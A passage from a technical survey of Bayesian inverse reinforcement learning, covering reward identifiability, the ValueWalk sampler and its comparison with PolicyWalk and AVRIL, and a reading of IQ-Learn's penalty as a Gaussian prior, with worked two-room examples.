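Now suppose the door out of room B jams, so that trying to leave B leads back to B. Under the original rewards, the best plan is to stay in A, which is worth 10. Under the rewards of 1, −0.9, 0.1 and 2, the best plan is to go to B and try to leave forever, earning 2 each time. If the original rewards are the true ones, an agent that follows this second plan from A earns a return of 0.9 instead of 10.

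After unlimited demonstrations with a working door, the posterior probability that going to B is now the best plan is 20% under the prior with independent rewards and 50% under the prior with independent Q-values. The demonstrations are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the priors.

If the reward can also depend on the next state, the demonstrations don't constrain it at all for pushing a door and remaining in B, because this never happened while the door worked. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* proves more generally that wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones, the expected reward can be anything, even if the learner knows the original Q-function exactly.

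People often want to infer a reward function because they expect the environment to change. Cao and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change with their circumstances, so patterns in past behaviour are a poor guide to the effects of a new economic policy. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank that wants to predict how its customers will respond to a different economic climate.

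### Data and assumptions that remove the ambiguity

Observing the expert under a second discount factor can distinguish rewards that produce identical behaviour under the first. The two sets of rewards in the example produce identical behaviour at a discount factor of 0.9, but at 0.5 the expert takes the better action 65% of the time under the original rewards and 80% under the others. Cao and colleagues prove that two discount factors, or two sets of transition probabilities, determine the reward up to an added constant if they are "value-distinguishing", meaning that only constant changes to the two sets of values can alter the reward in the same way in both settings. The two rooms satisfy this condition with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, and also when the door works in one setting and is jammed in the other.

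The two settings must also differ enough for the change in behaviour to be detectable. The theorem still applies at discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, but the behaviour at 0.89 varies only from 72.9% to 73.3%. Detecting that difference would take tens of thousands of decisions.

The theorem also assumes that the learner knows the discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) examines the case where they are unknown. In a toy environment with two experts, every pair of assumed discount factors had its own reward function that reproduced both experts' behaviour. About 40% of these reward functions generalised poorly to new tasks.

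A known deadline can replace the second discount factor. At the last step no later rewards follow, so the expert's choice depends only on the immediate rewards. With one step left in room A, the expert stays 52% of the time under the original rewards and 87% under the other rewards. Kim and colleagues study soft-optimal experts in deterministic environments where every state-action pair can eventually lead to every other. They prove that the expert's behavior under a long enough deadline determines the reward up to a constant if and only if the lengths of the possible loops have no common divisor above 1.

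A single state where the agent can stay put is enough, since it creates a loop of length 1. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend that a neuroscientist studying what mice want build a maze where the mouse can remain still. Cao and colleagues extend the result to random environments, under stronger conditions on how much actions affect where the agent goes. Some such condition is necessary because, if every action leads to a random state, an expert who loves one state behaves exactly like an expert who is indifferent.

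Economists usually assume that they know the reward of one action in every state. Kang proves that these rewards and the policy together determine the values, and hence all the other rewards. In the soft version of the two rooms, if staying in A earns 0.718 and has a log-probability of −0.313, the value of A must satisfy $V(A) = 0.718 + 0.9\,V(A) + 0.313$, which gives 10.31. A well-known study of bus maintenance uses engine replacement as the known action, assuming its cost instead of estimating it from the data.

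People often set the reward of such an action to zero when they don't know it. Kang calls this a normalization and not a restriction, which is correct for the original behaviour, because every policy remains possible. But this choice can do harm in a changed environment. Setting the reward for staying to zero in both rooms gives −10 for moving from A and 10 for moving from B. With a jammed door, an agent with these rewards would go to B and push the door forever.

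Another option is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. Two actions in the same state then have different Q-values only because they lead to different next states, so the demonstrations do reveal differences between state values. In the two rooms, only a constant remains undetermined, because any other shaping would give staying and moving different rewards.

This assumption explains two results from the nine-state gridworld used to test ValueWalk. The expert never entered a dangerous square with a reward of −30, yet Bajgar and colleagues recovered a strongly negative posterior for that reward, because the expert's detours showed that the square's value was low. They also found that the goal's reward, which was actually 10, could plausibly be slightly negative, but only if the other rewards were negative too. At a discount factor of 0.9, lowering the goal's reward by 10 and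 every other reward by 1 lowers all the values by 10 and leaves the behaviour unchanged. The same behaviour could therefore come from an expert heading for something good or escaping from something bad, and the probability of each explanation depends on the prior.

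## ValueWalk: sampling Q-values under a prior on rewards

Some errors in a reward prior never disappear, so a sampler should use exactly the prior that its user chose. PolicyWalk does this, but it has to solve a planning problem for the rewards it proposes. ValueWalk (Bajgar et al., 2024) also keeps the prior on rewards, but it avoids planning by sampling Q-values and computing the rewards from them.

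### The algorithm in a finite environment

Each position of the chain is a list of Q-values, one for every state-action pair. To decide whether to move to a proposed list, the program takes these steps:

1. Find the greedy action in each state under the proposed Q-values.
2. Build the state-action transition matrix $\bar P$ for these greedy actions.
3. Compute the rewards $R = (I-\gamma\bar P)\,Q$. This is the inverse Bellman operator in matrix form.
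4. Evaluate the reward prior at $R$ and multiply it by $\det(I-\gamma\bar P)$. The result is the prior density of the Q-values.
5. Evaluate the Boltzmann likelihood of the demonstrations, which needs only the Q-values.
6. Multiply the prior density by the likelihood to get the posterior density, up to a constant.
7. Compare this density with the one at the current position, and accept or reject the proposal. If the chain moves, store the new Q-values and their rewards together.

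In the two-room example, let each reward have an independent normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let $\beta = 1$. The expert demonstrated two decisions, staying in A once and moving from B once. The proposal raises the Q-value for staying in B from 8 to 9.2, which makes staying the greedy action there.

| | Current position | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Q-values (A stay, A move, B stay, B move) | 10, 9, 8, 9 | 10, 9, 9.2, 9 |
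| Rewards | 1, 0.9, −0.1, 0 | 1, 0.72, 0.92, 0 |
| Reward prior (without its constant) | 0.403 | 0.307 |
| Determinant | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Likelihood | 0.534 | 0.329 |
| Product | 0.0215 | 0.0010 |

A random-walk sampler would accept this proposal with probability 4.7%, the ratio of the two products. Without the determinant, the probability would be 47%.

Bajgar and colleagues use HMC with the No-U-Turn sampler instead of a random walk. The program then repeats steps 1 to 6 at every leapfrog step, and it also needs the slope of the log density. For a normal reward prior with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the slope in the direction of $Q(s,a)$ is

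$$\beta\,\big(n(s,a) - n(s)\,\pi(a|s)\big) - \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\big[(I-\gamma\bar P)^\top R\big](s,a)$$

Here $n(s,a)$ counts how often the expert took action $a$ in state $s$, $n(s)$ counts all decisions in that state, and $\pi$ is the Boltzmann policy. The part with $\beta$ moves the predicted choices towards the observed ones, and the rest moves the rewards towards zero. Computing the slope from this formula takes little more than a matrix multiplication.

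### Why the rewards follow the right posterior

The chain moves through Q-values, but the user wants samples of rewards. Bajgar and colleagues use a condition called detailed balance to prove that the stored rewards are valid samples. A chain satisfies this condition if, in the long run, it moves from any point to any other as often as it moves back. Detailed balance guarantees that the target distribution stays the same from one step to the next.

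Write $q(Q'|Q)$ for the density of a move from $Q$ to $Q'$. Detailed balance for the posterior over Q-values then reads

$$p(Q|\mathcal D)\,q(Q'|Q) = p(Q'|\mathcal D)\,q(Q|Q')$$

To restate this in terms of rewards, the proof corrects each density for the change of variables. The left-hand side gains one determinant factor for the starting point and one for the destination. The right-hand side gains the same two factors in the opposite order, so the equation still holds.

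Q-functions and reward functions correspond one to one, so the chain over rewards is the chain over Q-functions with each Q-function replaced by its reward function.

The theorem applies only in the long run. It assumes that the chain can reach every region with positive probability, but does not bound how long that takes. It also relies on the one-to-one map, which can fail in the softmax version that Bajgar and colleagues ran. Asadi and Littman showed that several Q-functions can then share a reward.

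*Implicit Policy for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves that each of these extra solutions corresponds to a policy at which a common training method, which improves a policy in small steps, would stop. The softmax version can therefore explain the demonstrations as coming from an expert stuck at such a policy instead of one who acts optimally. The sharpness of this softmax is a setting of the sampler, separate from the expert's $\beta$, so a user can raise it to get closer to the greedy version.

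### Jumps where the greedy action changes

With the greedy policy, the density jumps wherever two actions tie for the highest Q-value. In the example, it falls tenfold as the Q-value for staying in B rises past 9. The rewards and the likelihood change continuously at that point, so the whole jump comes from the determinant.

When the greedy action changes in one state, the density jumps by a factor of at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. This is because, for any state $s$, the determinant is $1-f$ times a number that doesn't depend on the action in $s$. Here $f$ is the expected discount when the agent first returns to $s$ (counting zero if it never does), so $1-f$ is between $1-\gamma$ and 1.

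HMC follows the slope of the log density, which does not reflect the jump, so the simulated ball rolls across a tie as if the determinant were the same on both sides. The samples are still correct because the acceptance test compares the full densities at the two ends of the path. Zhou, Gram-Hansen and colleagues (2018), in *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Probabilistic Programs with Discontinuities*, point out that HMC remains valid for densities with jumps but can reject many more proposals. *Structured Voronoi Sampling* (2023) explains that the leapfrog steps are still reversible and preserve volume, but a jump can make the ball's total energy at the end very different from its energy at the start. If the path is otherwise exact, a proposal that crosses from "go to A and stay" into "stay in both" is accepted only 10% of the time. According to *Nonparametric Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2021),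 convergence can become extremely slow in such cases.

Some variants of HMC treat a jump as a step in the ground. If the ball is fast enough, it climbs the step and loses some speed; otherwise it bounces back. *Numerical Generalized Randomized Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for piecewise smooth target densities* (2025) describes this approach and an alternative that draws the ball's initial momentum from a Laplace distribution in the directions with jumps. In ValueWalk, the bouncing version would have to detect every tie along the path. The softmax version avoids this by turning each jump into a steep slope, although the sampler then needs a small step size near the ties.

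A sampler that works directly on rewards does not have this problem. The optimal Q-values change continuously with the rewards, so the density over rewards has abrupt changes of slope but no jumps.

### Sampling the transition probabilities too

If the transition probabilities are unknown, ValueWalk can sample them together with the Q-values. Each proposal then includes a transition matrix, and the program multiplies the density by a prior on that matrix. It also includes the probability of each observed next state in the likelihood. These probabilities cancel when the transitions are known, but not here, because they differ between proposals.

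This makes the reward posterior account for uncertainty about the environment. Suppose that moving from B succeeds with an unknown probability $p$ and otherwise leaves the agent in B. With the original Q-values, the reward for moving is $9 - 0.9\,(10p + 9(1-p)) = 0.9\,(1-p)$. If $p$ is between 0.8 and 1, the reward is between 0 and 0.18, even if the Q-values are certain. The expert's choices can also provide information about $p$, because the model assumes that the expert knows the environment.

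The determinant keeps its form, with no extra factor for the new unknowns, because the change of variables converts Q-values to rewards but leaves the transition matrix unchanged.

Bajgar and colleagues also describe a simpler option for finite environments. It estimates the transition probabilities from observed frequencies and applies the reward prior only to state-action pairs that occur in the demonstrations. This leaves every action that the expert never took without a prior. Lowering the Q-value of such an action makes the expert's choices more likely, and the formula sets no lower bound on that Q-value. As the Q-value falls, the density approaches a positive limit instead of zero, so it has infinite total mass and isn't a probability distribution. A separate prior on the Q-values would solve this but would also change the prior on rewards.

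### Checking the samples against PolicyWalk

Bajgar and colleagues tested the finite algorithm on the nine-square gridworld described earlier, with known transitions and 50 steps of demonstrations. The agent starts in the top left corner, with the dangerous square between it and the goal in the top right. Each state's reward had an independent normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. Since the rewards depend only on the state, the algorithm sampled nine state values instead of a Q-value for every state-action pair.

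Bajgar and colleagues drew 1,000 samples with ValueWalk after 100 warm-up steps. They calculated a standard convergence measure that compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. It should be close to 1, and was at most 1.01 for every reward.

They then compared the samples for each of the nine rewards with those from PolicyWalk, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. All nine p-values were above 0.2. If all 1,000 ValueWalk samples entered the test and were nearly independent, no gap was larger than about 3.4 percentage points, so the test could have missed small errors but not large ones.

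These tests check each reward separately, so they would miss an error in how the rewards vary together, which matters in this gridworld. In nearly all of ValueWalk's samples, the dangerous square had a lower reward than either of the two squares below it, which explains the expert's detour. Some pairs of rewards were strongly correlated, and their joint distribution had sharp edges that no normal distribution could reproduce.

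### How much time each change saves

PolicyWalk differs from ValueWalk in two ways: it proposes random steps on a grid instead of using HMC, and it works with rewards instead of values. To measure the two effects separately, Bajgar and colleagues included their version of PolicyWalk with HMC. They ran all three methods on gridworlds of 3 by 3, 6 by 6 and 12 by 12 squares, and measured the seconds of computing time per effective sample:

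| States | PolicyWalk | PolicyWalk with HMC | ValueWalk | Speed-up from HMC | Further speed-up from using values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| 36 | 9.00 | 4.18 | 0.71 | 2.2 | 5.9 |
| 144 | 246.43 | 18.44 | 0.77 | 13 | 24 |

In the smallest gridworld, nearly all of ValueWalk's speedup over the original PolicyWalk comes from sampling Q-values rather than from HMC. With 144 states, ValueWalk is 320 times as fast, with a factor of 13 due to HMC and a factor of 24 due to sampling Q-values. At these rates, 1,000 effective samples would take 68 hours with PolicyWalk, 5 hours with PolicyWalk and HMC, and 13 minutes with ValueWalk.

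Comparing ValueWalk only with the original PolicyWalk would therefore greatly overstate the benefit of avoiding planning. Even the factor of 24 reflects more than planning time, because the posterior has a different shape in value space, which can make successive samples more or less correlated and so change the time per effective sample. The experiment also didn't include a version of ValueWalk with random proposals, so we can't tell from it how much using values would help without HMC.

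ValueWalk's time increased by only 8% between 36 and 144 states, even though each step involves larger matrices. Three grid sizes with one figure each are too few to predict how the method would behave with thousands of states.

### Neural networks and the missing determinant

In many tasks the state is a list of continuous measurements, such as the angle and speed of a pole. A table can't store the infinitely many Q-values that result, so Bajgar and colleagues represent the Q-function with a neural network and use HMC to sample the network's weights.

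For each proposed set of weights, the program calculates the reward at a finite list of evaluation points, which are state-action pairs chosen by the user. At each point, it subtracts the discounted largest Q-value of the next state from the point's Q-value. (The published pseudocode omits the discount factor here, but the equation in the text includes it.) The reward prior is a Gaussian process, so the rewards at these points have a joint normal density. HMC uses the product of this density and the likelihood.

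This formula has no determinant, and in general it can't have one. A determinant requires a square matrix, so the number of evaluation points would have to equal the number of weights. The map from weights to rewards would also have to be one-to-one, which it isn't in a network with one hidden layer. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the Q-function, so many sets of weights give the same rewards.

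As a result, the sampler uses a different prior from the one the user stated. If there are more weights than evaluation points, the effective density of a list of rewards is the stated density multiplied by the volume of weights that produce those rewards. This volume depends on the network's architecture.

For example, suppose an action ends the episode, so its reward equals its Q-value, and the network computes this Q-value as the product of two weights between −3 and 3. Far more pairs of weights have a product near 0 than near 3. The density of the product $q$ is proportional to $\log(9/|q|)$, which is 4.1 times as high at 0.1 as at 3. The sampler therefore multiplies the stated prior's odds of a reward of 0.1 rather than 3 by 4.1. If the network multiplies three weights, the factor is 6.5.

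The choice of evaluation points also changes the effective prior. Suppose the network can only represent a reward that is the same everywhere, and the stated prior has a standard deviation of 1 at each point. If the points are far apart, their rewards are independent under the Gaussian process, so their densities multiply. The standard deviation of the common reward then falls to $1/\sqrt{25} = 0.2$ with 25 points and to 0.1 with 100 points, even though the user's beliefs about the reward haven't changed.

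The published formula also lacks a prior on the weights. The networks in these experiments use hidden units whose output levels off at −1 for very negative inputs. Once a unit's bias is so low that its output is −1 for all the data, lowering the bias further doesn't change the Q-values. The density is then constant over an infinite range of biases, so it can't integrate to one. Adding a prior on the weights fixes this but also influences the rewards.

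More demonstrations will correct the effective prior's distribution over the expert's policy, but not its distribution over values given that policy. Here too, the user can plot the implied rewards beforehand by adding a prior on the weights and running the sampler without demonstrations.

### The error from using a single next state

The inverse Bellman operator requires the expected value of the next state. If the program has a model of the environment or a simulator, it can draw several next states for each evaluation point and average their values. If it has only recorded demonstrations, it uses the one state that followed, as Bajgar and colleagues did in their control experiments.

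Calculating the reward from a single next state gives the exact answer in a deterministic environment, but in a random one the result is correct only on average. In the earlier example, where moving from B succeeds 80% of the time, the calculated reward was 0 after a success and 0.9 after a failure, while the correct reward was 0.18.

A normal prior, however, penalises the square of the reward, so the penalty doesn't depend on the average estimate alone. The correct square is $0.18^2 = 0.032$, but the average square of the two estimates is $0.2 \times 0.9^2 = 0.162$, five times as large. The difference is $\gamma^2$ times the variance of the next state's value. This unwarranted penalty is smaller for Q-functions that give the possible next states similar values, so the sampler is biased towards them.

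A smooth Gaussian process makes the bias worse because it assigns similar rewards to similar situations and treats each single-state estimate as the actual reward. Suppose the rewards at two nearby points each have a prior standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.99. The difference between them then has a standard deviation of 0.14. If one move succeeds and the other fails, the calculated rewards differ by 0.9, which is more than six standard deviations. To make such observations plausible, the sampler has to give the two rooms almost equal values.

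Bajgar and colleagues use the same shortcut in their later variational method, and argue that many transitions from similar states improve the approximation. More transitions do improve the approximation of the average reward, but they don't remove the bias, because each one adds its own squared error to the penalty. Averaging over $k$ simulated next states before evaluating the prior divides the extra variance by $k$.

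### Three control tasks

AVRIL was the main competitor for continuous states. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed it for settings such as intensive care, where the learner has records of past treatment but can't experiment on patients. AVRIL trains one network that gives a single Q-value for each state and action, and another that gives the mean and variance of a normal distribution over the reward. Its objective combines the likelihood of the expert's actions with a penalty for moving the reward distribution away from the prior. With only these two terms, the likelihood would not depend on the reward, as *X-KD* (2026) points out, so AVRIL also favours Q-values whose implied reward, $Q(s,a) - \gamma Q(s',a')$, is likely under the reward distribution, where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next recorded state and action. Chan and van der Schaar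 concede that fitting one Q-function to a distribution of rewards is theoretically suspect. Doing so makes the reward distribution too narrow. In the nine-state gridworld, AVRIL assigned extremely low probability to the true rewards of both the goal and the dangerous square.

Bajgar and colleagues compared the two methods on three simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a double pendulum (Acrobot) and landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander). They gave the learner 1, 3, 7, 10 or 15 trajectories from Chan and van der Schaar's demonstrations. The resulting policy took the action with the highest median Q-value over the posterior samples, and they scored it on 300 new episodes.

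With 15 trajectories, both methods performed close to the expert's level, but ValueWalk got there with fewer demonstrations. Its predictions of the expert's actions in 100 held-out trajectories also improved and became more confident with more data. AVRIL's predictions improved consistently only on Lunar Lander, where they started out very poor. With few demonstrations, the average log-probability it gave the expert's action there was about −10, equivalent to a probability of 1 in 20,000, even though there are only four actions to choose from.

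Bajgar and colleagues suggest that ValueWalk does better with little data because it represents uncertainty about the Q-function. The results fit this explanation but don't rule out others. ValueWalk combines the predictions of many networks, which often helps even if the networks aren't samples from a posterior. The methods also used different network sizes, although AVRIL performed about the same or worse when Bajgar and colleagues gave it networks as small as ValueWalk's.

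The experiments measure actions, not rewards, so they can't show whether the reward posterior is accurate. They are also a lenient test of the single-state shortcut, because the standard versions of CartPole and Acrobot are deterministic and using one next state causes no error there.

ValueWalk took between 2 and 19 hours per run, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL. Most ValueWalk runs used a powerful graphics card, an Nvidia RTX 3090, while those with few trajectories used an ordinary processor. ValueWalk's networks were very small, with one hidden layer of 8 units for CartPole, one of 16 for Acrobot, and two of 24 for Lunar Lander. If each network takes the state as input and produces one Q-value per action, the three have 58, 163 and 916 weights respectively. AVRIL's Q-network for Lunar Lander, with two layers of 64 units, has about 5,000.

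Avoiding planning is therefore not enough to make MCMC practical for large networks. Every leapfrog step still processes all the evaluation points and demonstrations, and the chain needs thousands of samples. After sampling, choosing an action takes less than a millisecond. Bajgar and colleagues argue that the method is still useful despite being slow, because it imitates experts better and because researchers can use its samples to measure how far faster approximations deviate from the true posterior. They later made this comparison for their own variational method.

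### When rewards share parameters

ValueWalk works best when there are as many values as unknown rewards, so it samples state values when the reward depends only on the state. If the reward also depends on the next state, Bajgar and colleagues recommend a separate value for each combination of state, action and next state. These rules don't cover rewards with fewer parameters than there are states.

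Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024) encountered such a case in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where the learner chooses the starting point of each new demonstration. One of their environments was a gridworld of 36 squares with several types of terrain. The learner knew the type of every square and the rewards for an ordinary path (−1) and the goal (100). It had to infer only the rewards of water, mud and lava, each with a uniform prior between −100 and 0. The researchers found ValueWalk unsuitable for this environment, but it performed well in another where every square had its own random reward.

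They don't explain the difference, but it follows from the number of unknowns. The three terrain rewards can produce only a three-dimensional surface of value functions in a 36-dimensional space. If ValueWalk changes the 36 values freely, the implied rewards will almost certainly differ between two squares of mud, or be something other than −1 on an ordinary path. Such a proposal has zero probability under the prior, so the chain never moves.

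A user could relax the prior by letting each known reward vary slightly around its true value. Bajgar and colleagues did this in a small illustration for their variational method, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for the known rewards and 10 for the unknown one. This makes sampling possible but inefficient, because HMC's steps must be small enough for the narrowest direction. If each step changes the rewards by about 0.1, crossing a range of 100 takes about 1,000 steps, unless the sampler rescales the directions first.

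*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* divides the work in the same way, using PolicyWalk for the terrain gridworld and ValueWalk for gridworlds of 64 and 100 squares with independent rewards. It uses HMC for both samplers. The team also tried AVRIL's approach but found its uncertainty estimates too unreliable for choosing demonstrations.

PolicyWalk has to plan in the terrain gridworld, but it proposes values for only three unknown rewards, and every proposal automatically respects the known ones. It took about 5 seconds on a single processor thread to draw 200 samples after 100 warm-up steps. In the 100-square gridworld, which has 100 unknown rewards, ValueWalk took about 5 minutes to draw 1,000 samples after the same warm-up, or about 16 times as long per step. The terrain gridworld is small and has few unknowns, so planning is fast enough that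 there is little reason to avoid it.

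## Inverse soft-Q learning as Bayesian inference

ValueWalk takes hours because it samples thousands of Q-functions. IQ-Learn, which Garg and colleagues built on the inverse soft Bellman operator, searches for only one. They derived it from an adversarial game between a reward and a policy, but its objective is close to a log posterior density. One part is the log-likelihood of the expert's actions, and the other acts like a Gaussian prior on the rewards.

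### From an adversarial game to a likelihood

The game is

$$\max_R \min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{E}[R(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R(s,a)] - H(\pi) - \psi(R)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_E$ and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ average over the state-action pairs that the expert and a policy $\pi$ visit, with weight $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ on step $t$. $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, averaged in the same way, and $\psi$ is a penalty on the reward. One player chooses a reward under which the expert outperforms every other policy, and the other player looks for the best competing policy. Solving this inner problem exactly requires planning for every reward, and training the two players against each other is often unstable.

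Garg and colleagues write the reward as $\mathcal{T}Q$. For a given $Q$, the best rival picks actions with probability proportional to $\exp Q(s,a)$, and its discounted reward plus entropy is the soft value $V$ of the starting state $s_0$. The second player's move now has a formula, so only a maximisation over $Q$ remains. With a squared penalty, the objective is

$$J(Q) = \mathbb{E}_E\big[(\mathcal{T}Q)(s,a)\big] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[V(s_0)] - \frac{1}{4\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_E\big[(\mathcal{T}Q)(s,a)^2\big]$$

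The game provably has a unique solution that can be found by maximising over $Q$. With continuous actions, the soft value is an integral with no simple formula, so the program also trains a policy network to approximate the softmax.

The first two terms simplify. Along the expert's path, the weighted average of $V(s_t) - \gamma V(s_{t+1})$ is

$$(1-\gamma)\big(V(s_0) - \gamma V(s_1) + \gamma V(s_1) - \gamma^2 V(s_2) + \dots\big) = (1-\gamma)V(s_0)$$

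Replacing the second term of $J$ with this average cancels the next-state values in the first term:

$$\mathbb{E}_E\big[Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s') - V(s) + \gamma V(s')\big] = \mathbb{E}_E\big[Q(s,a) - V(s)\big] = \mathbb{E}_E\big[\log \pi_Q(a|s)\big]$$

Here $\pi_Q$ is the softmax policy. Without the penalty, the game therefore amounts to fitting a softmax classifier to the expert's choices. The transition probabilities no longer appear, so knowledge of the environment affects the exact solution only through the penalty.

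When the learner has only recorded demonstrations, Garg and colleagues make this replacement in their code, because estimating $V$ at the starting states alone led to overfitting. The cancellation is then exact for any set of recorded transitions.

### The penalty as a Gaussian prior

Multiplying the offline objective by the number of recorded decisions gives

$$\sum_i \log \pi_Q(a_i|s_i) - \frac{1}{4\alpha}\sum_i R_i^2$$

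where $R_i$ is the reward that $Q$ implies for the $i$-th decision. The logarithm of a normal density with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ is $-R^2/(2\sigma^2)$ plus a constant. Matching the coefficients gives a variance of $2\alpha$ per recorded decision.

Garg and colleagues define this coefficient inconsistently. It is $\alpha$ in their overview of possible penalties, which gives a variance of $1/(2\alpha)$, but $1/(4\alpha)$ in the implementation section and the appendix, which gives a variance of $2\alpha$. The two conventions agree only at $\alpha = 0.5$, where the variance is 1. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the variances are 5 and 0.2. The implementation's convention applies below.

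If every state-action pair occurred exactly once, the maximum of this sum would be the most probable reward function under a Gaussian prior. Each Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward function, so maximising over Q-functions finds the same reward as maximising over rewards, and the determinant isn't needed. The determinant does affect the peak of the density over Q-functions, which is generally a different point, shifted towards Q-functions whose agents rarely return to the same state. It is also needed for sampling, because running HMC on this sum without adding the log-determinant would draw rewards from the wrong distribution.

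### A prior that depends on the data

IQ-Learn counts the prior term for each reward once per visit to its state-action pair in the demonstrations, whereas a real posterior counts it only once. A pair that occurs $m$ times therefore has an effective prior variance of $2\alpha/m$, and a pair that never occurs has no prior.

As a result, the penalty grows as fast as the likelihood, so more demonstrations don't outweigh it. Suppose a task ends after a single choice between two actions, and the expert takes the better one 73.1% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and unlimited demonstrations, IQ-Learn returns rewards of 0.14 and −0.38, which imply a probability of only 62.8% for the better action. A fixed prior with variance 1 would give rewards of 0.5 and −0.5, which imply the correct 73.1%. The two IQ-Learn rewards differ in size because the expert takes the worse action less often, which weakens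 the penalty on that action's reward. A larger $\alpha$ brings the fitted choice probabilities closer to the expert's, but the ratio between the two rewards stays the same.

No penalty limits how far Q-values can fall for actions the expert never took, as in ValueWalk's simpler option for unknown transitions. When states are continuous, a recorded state rarely occurs twice, so the data usually contain only one action per state. The objective then approaches its upper limit of zero as the rewards of all demonstrated actions go to zero and those of all other actions go to minus infinity. No finite Q-function reaches this limit, so there is no most probable reward, and the result depends on how flexible the network is and when training stops.

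Garg and colleagues also consider a hard limit on the size of the rewards, which corresponds to a uniform prior and doesn't depend on visit counts. They suggest enforcing it by limiting the Q-values to the range that such rewards could produce, but this still allows rewards far above the limit. For example, with a reward limit of 0.5, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9, Q-values can lie anywhere between −11.9 and 11.9. A Q-value of 11.9, followed by a state where both Q-values are −11.9, implies a reward of 22.

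### Penalising the learner's states as well

In continuous control tasks, penalising only the expert's state-action pairs made training unstable, so in practice Garg and colleagues also penalised the pairs that the learner visits. *LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) analyses the effect of this change. When the expert's and learner's pairs are weighted equally, the penalty is $\frac{c}{2}\mathbb{E}_E[R^2] + \frac{c}{2}\mathbb{E}_\pi[R^2]$.

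For a given policy, each version has a best reward for every state-action pair. Suppose an action accounts for 1% of the expert's visits and 10% of the learner's. With $\alpha = 0.5$, penalizing only the expert's pairs gives this action a reward of $1 - 10 = -9$. Adding an equal penalty on the learner's pairs ($c = 1$) gives $(0.01 - 0.10)/(0.01 + 0.10) = -0.82$. If the expert never takes the action, the first reward is minus infinity and the second is −1. In general, penalizing both sets of pairs keeps the best reward between $-1/c$ and $1/c$.

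Completing the square turns the reward terms into a regression with fixed targets of $1/c$ for the expert's pairs and $-1/c$ for the learner's. These targets result from combining a penalty centred on zero with the game's objective, which increases with reward on the expert's pairs and decreases with reward on the learner's, so they aren't prior means.

If the learner follows $\pi_Q$, the average $\mathbb{E}_\pi[R^2]$ in the extra penalty depends only on the reward and the environment, not on the demonstrations, so the penalty could in principle be part of a prior. That prior would not be Gaussian, because the penalty hardly restricts the rewards of actions the agent avoids. Al-Hafez and colleagues also point out that the softmax of $Q$ no longer solves the inner problem once the penalty depends on the policy. They train an additional network to correct for this, but the correction made little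 difference in their experiments.

Other changes in LS-IQ move further from inference over rewards. The final algorithm pushes the expert's Q-values towards $1/(c(1-\gamma))$, which is 100 for $c = 1$ and a discount factor of 0.99, instead of pushing the expert's rewards towards $1/c$. Al-Hafez and colleagues concede that this isn't strictly equivalent to the original problem, but it improved performance considerably. They also give terminal states a value of 100 after an expert transition and −100 after a learner transition. This helped in a toy task where IQ-Learn didn't learn to avoid ending the episode early, but no single reward function is consistent with both values.

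*RIZE* (Karimi and Ebadzadeh, 2025) keeps the terms of the game and centres the squared penalty on two adjustable numbers, one for the expert's rewards and one for the learner's. Training moves each number towards the current average reward in its group, so the penalty restricts how much rewards vary within a group but not their average level. In Bayesian terms, the method estimates its prior means from the rewards it is inferring, and a state-action pair that both the expert and the learner visit has two prior means. With three demonstrations, RIZE was the only method compared that reached expert level on Humanoid, a simulated walking task. It also learns a distribution over returns, but this describes the randomness of outcomes under one reward function, not uncertainty about which reward is correct.

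### Which reward the penalty selects

The likelihood can't determine the level of the Q-values in a state, and Kang shows how this carries over to IQ-Learn. Adding any function $c(s)$ to the Q-values raises the first term of $J$ by $(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[c(s_0)]$ and lowers the second by the same amount, so only the penalty can differ between the shifted versions. Kang concludes that IQ-Learn uses the penalty to select a reward and does not identify the true one.

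In the two-room example, we can calculate this choice. Suppose the penalty is weak enough that the fitted policy matches the expert's, and the record is long. The expert then spends 73.1% of its time in A. The table compares the original soft rewards with two alternatives that produce exactly the same behaviour:

| Room and action | Original soft reward | Smallest sum of squares, all pairs equal | Smallest sum of squares, weighted by visits |
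|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| A, move | 0.62 | −0.03 | −0.27 |
| B, stay | −0.38 | −0.52 | −0.77 |
| B, move | −0.28 | 0.03 | −0.21 |

The third column shows the most probable reward under independent normal priors with equal variance, and the last column shows the reward IQ-Learn selects. More than half of the expert's decisions are to stay in A, so the weighting pulls the reward for staying closest to zero relative to the third column. Short demonstrations that all start in B would give different weights and therefore another reward for the same expert.

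Garg and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between learned and true rewards on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The penalty can therefore select a reward close to the true one in a particular task, but the ambiguity remains. They acknowledge that the learned rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, which makes them hard to transfer to a new environment.

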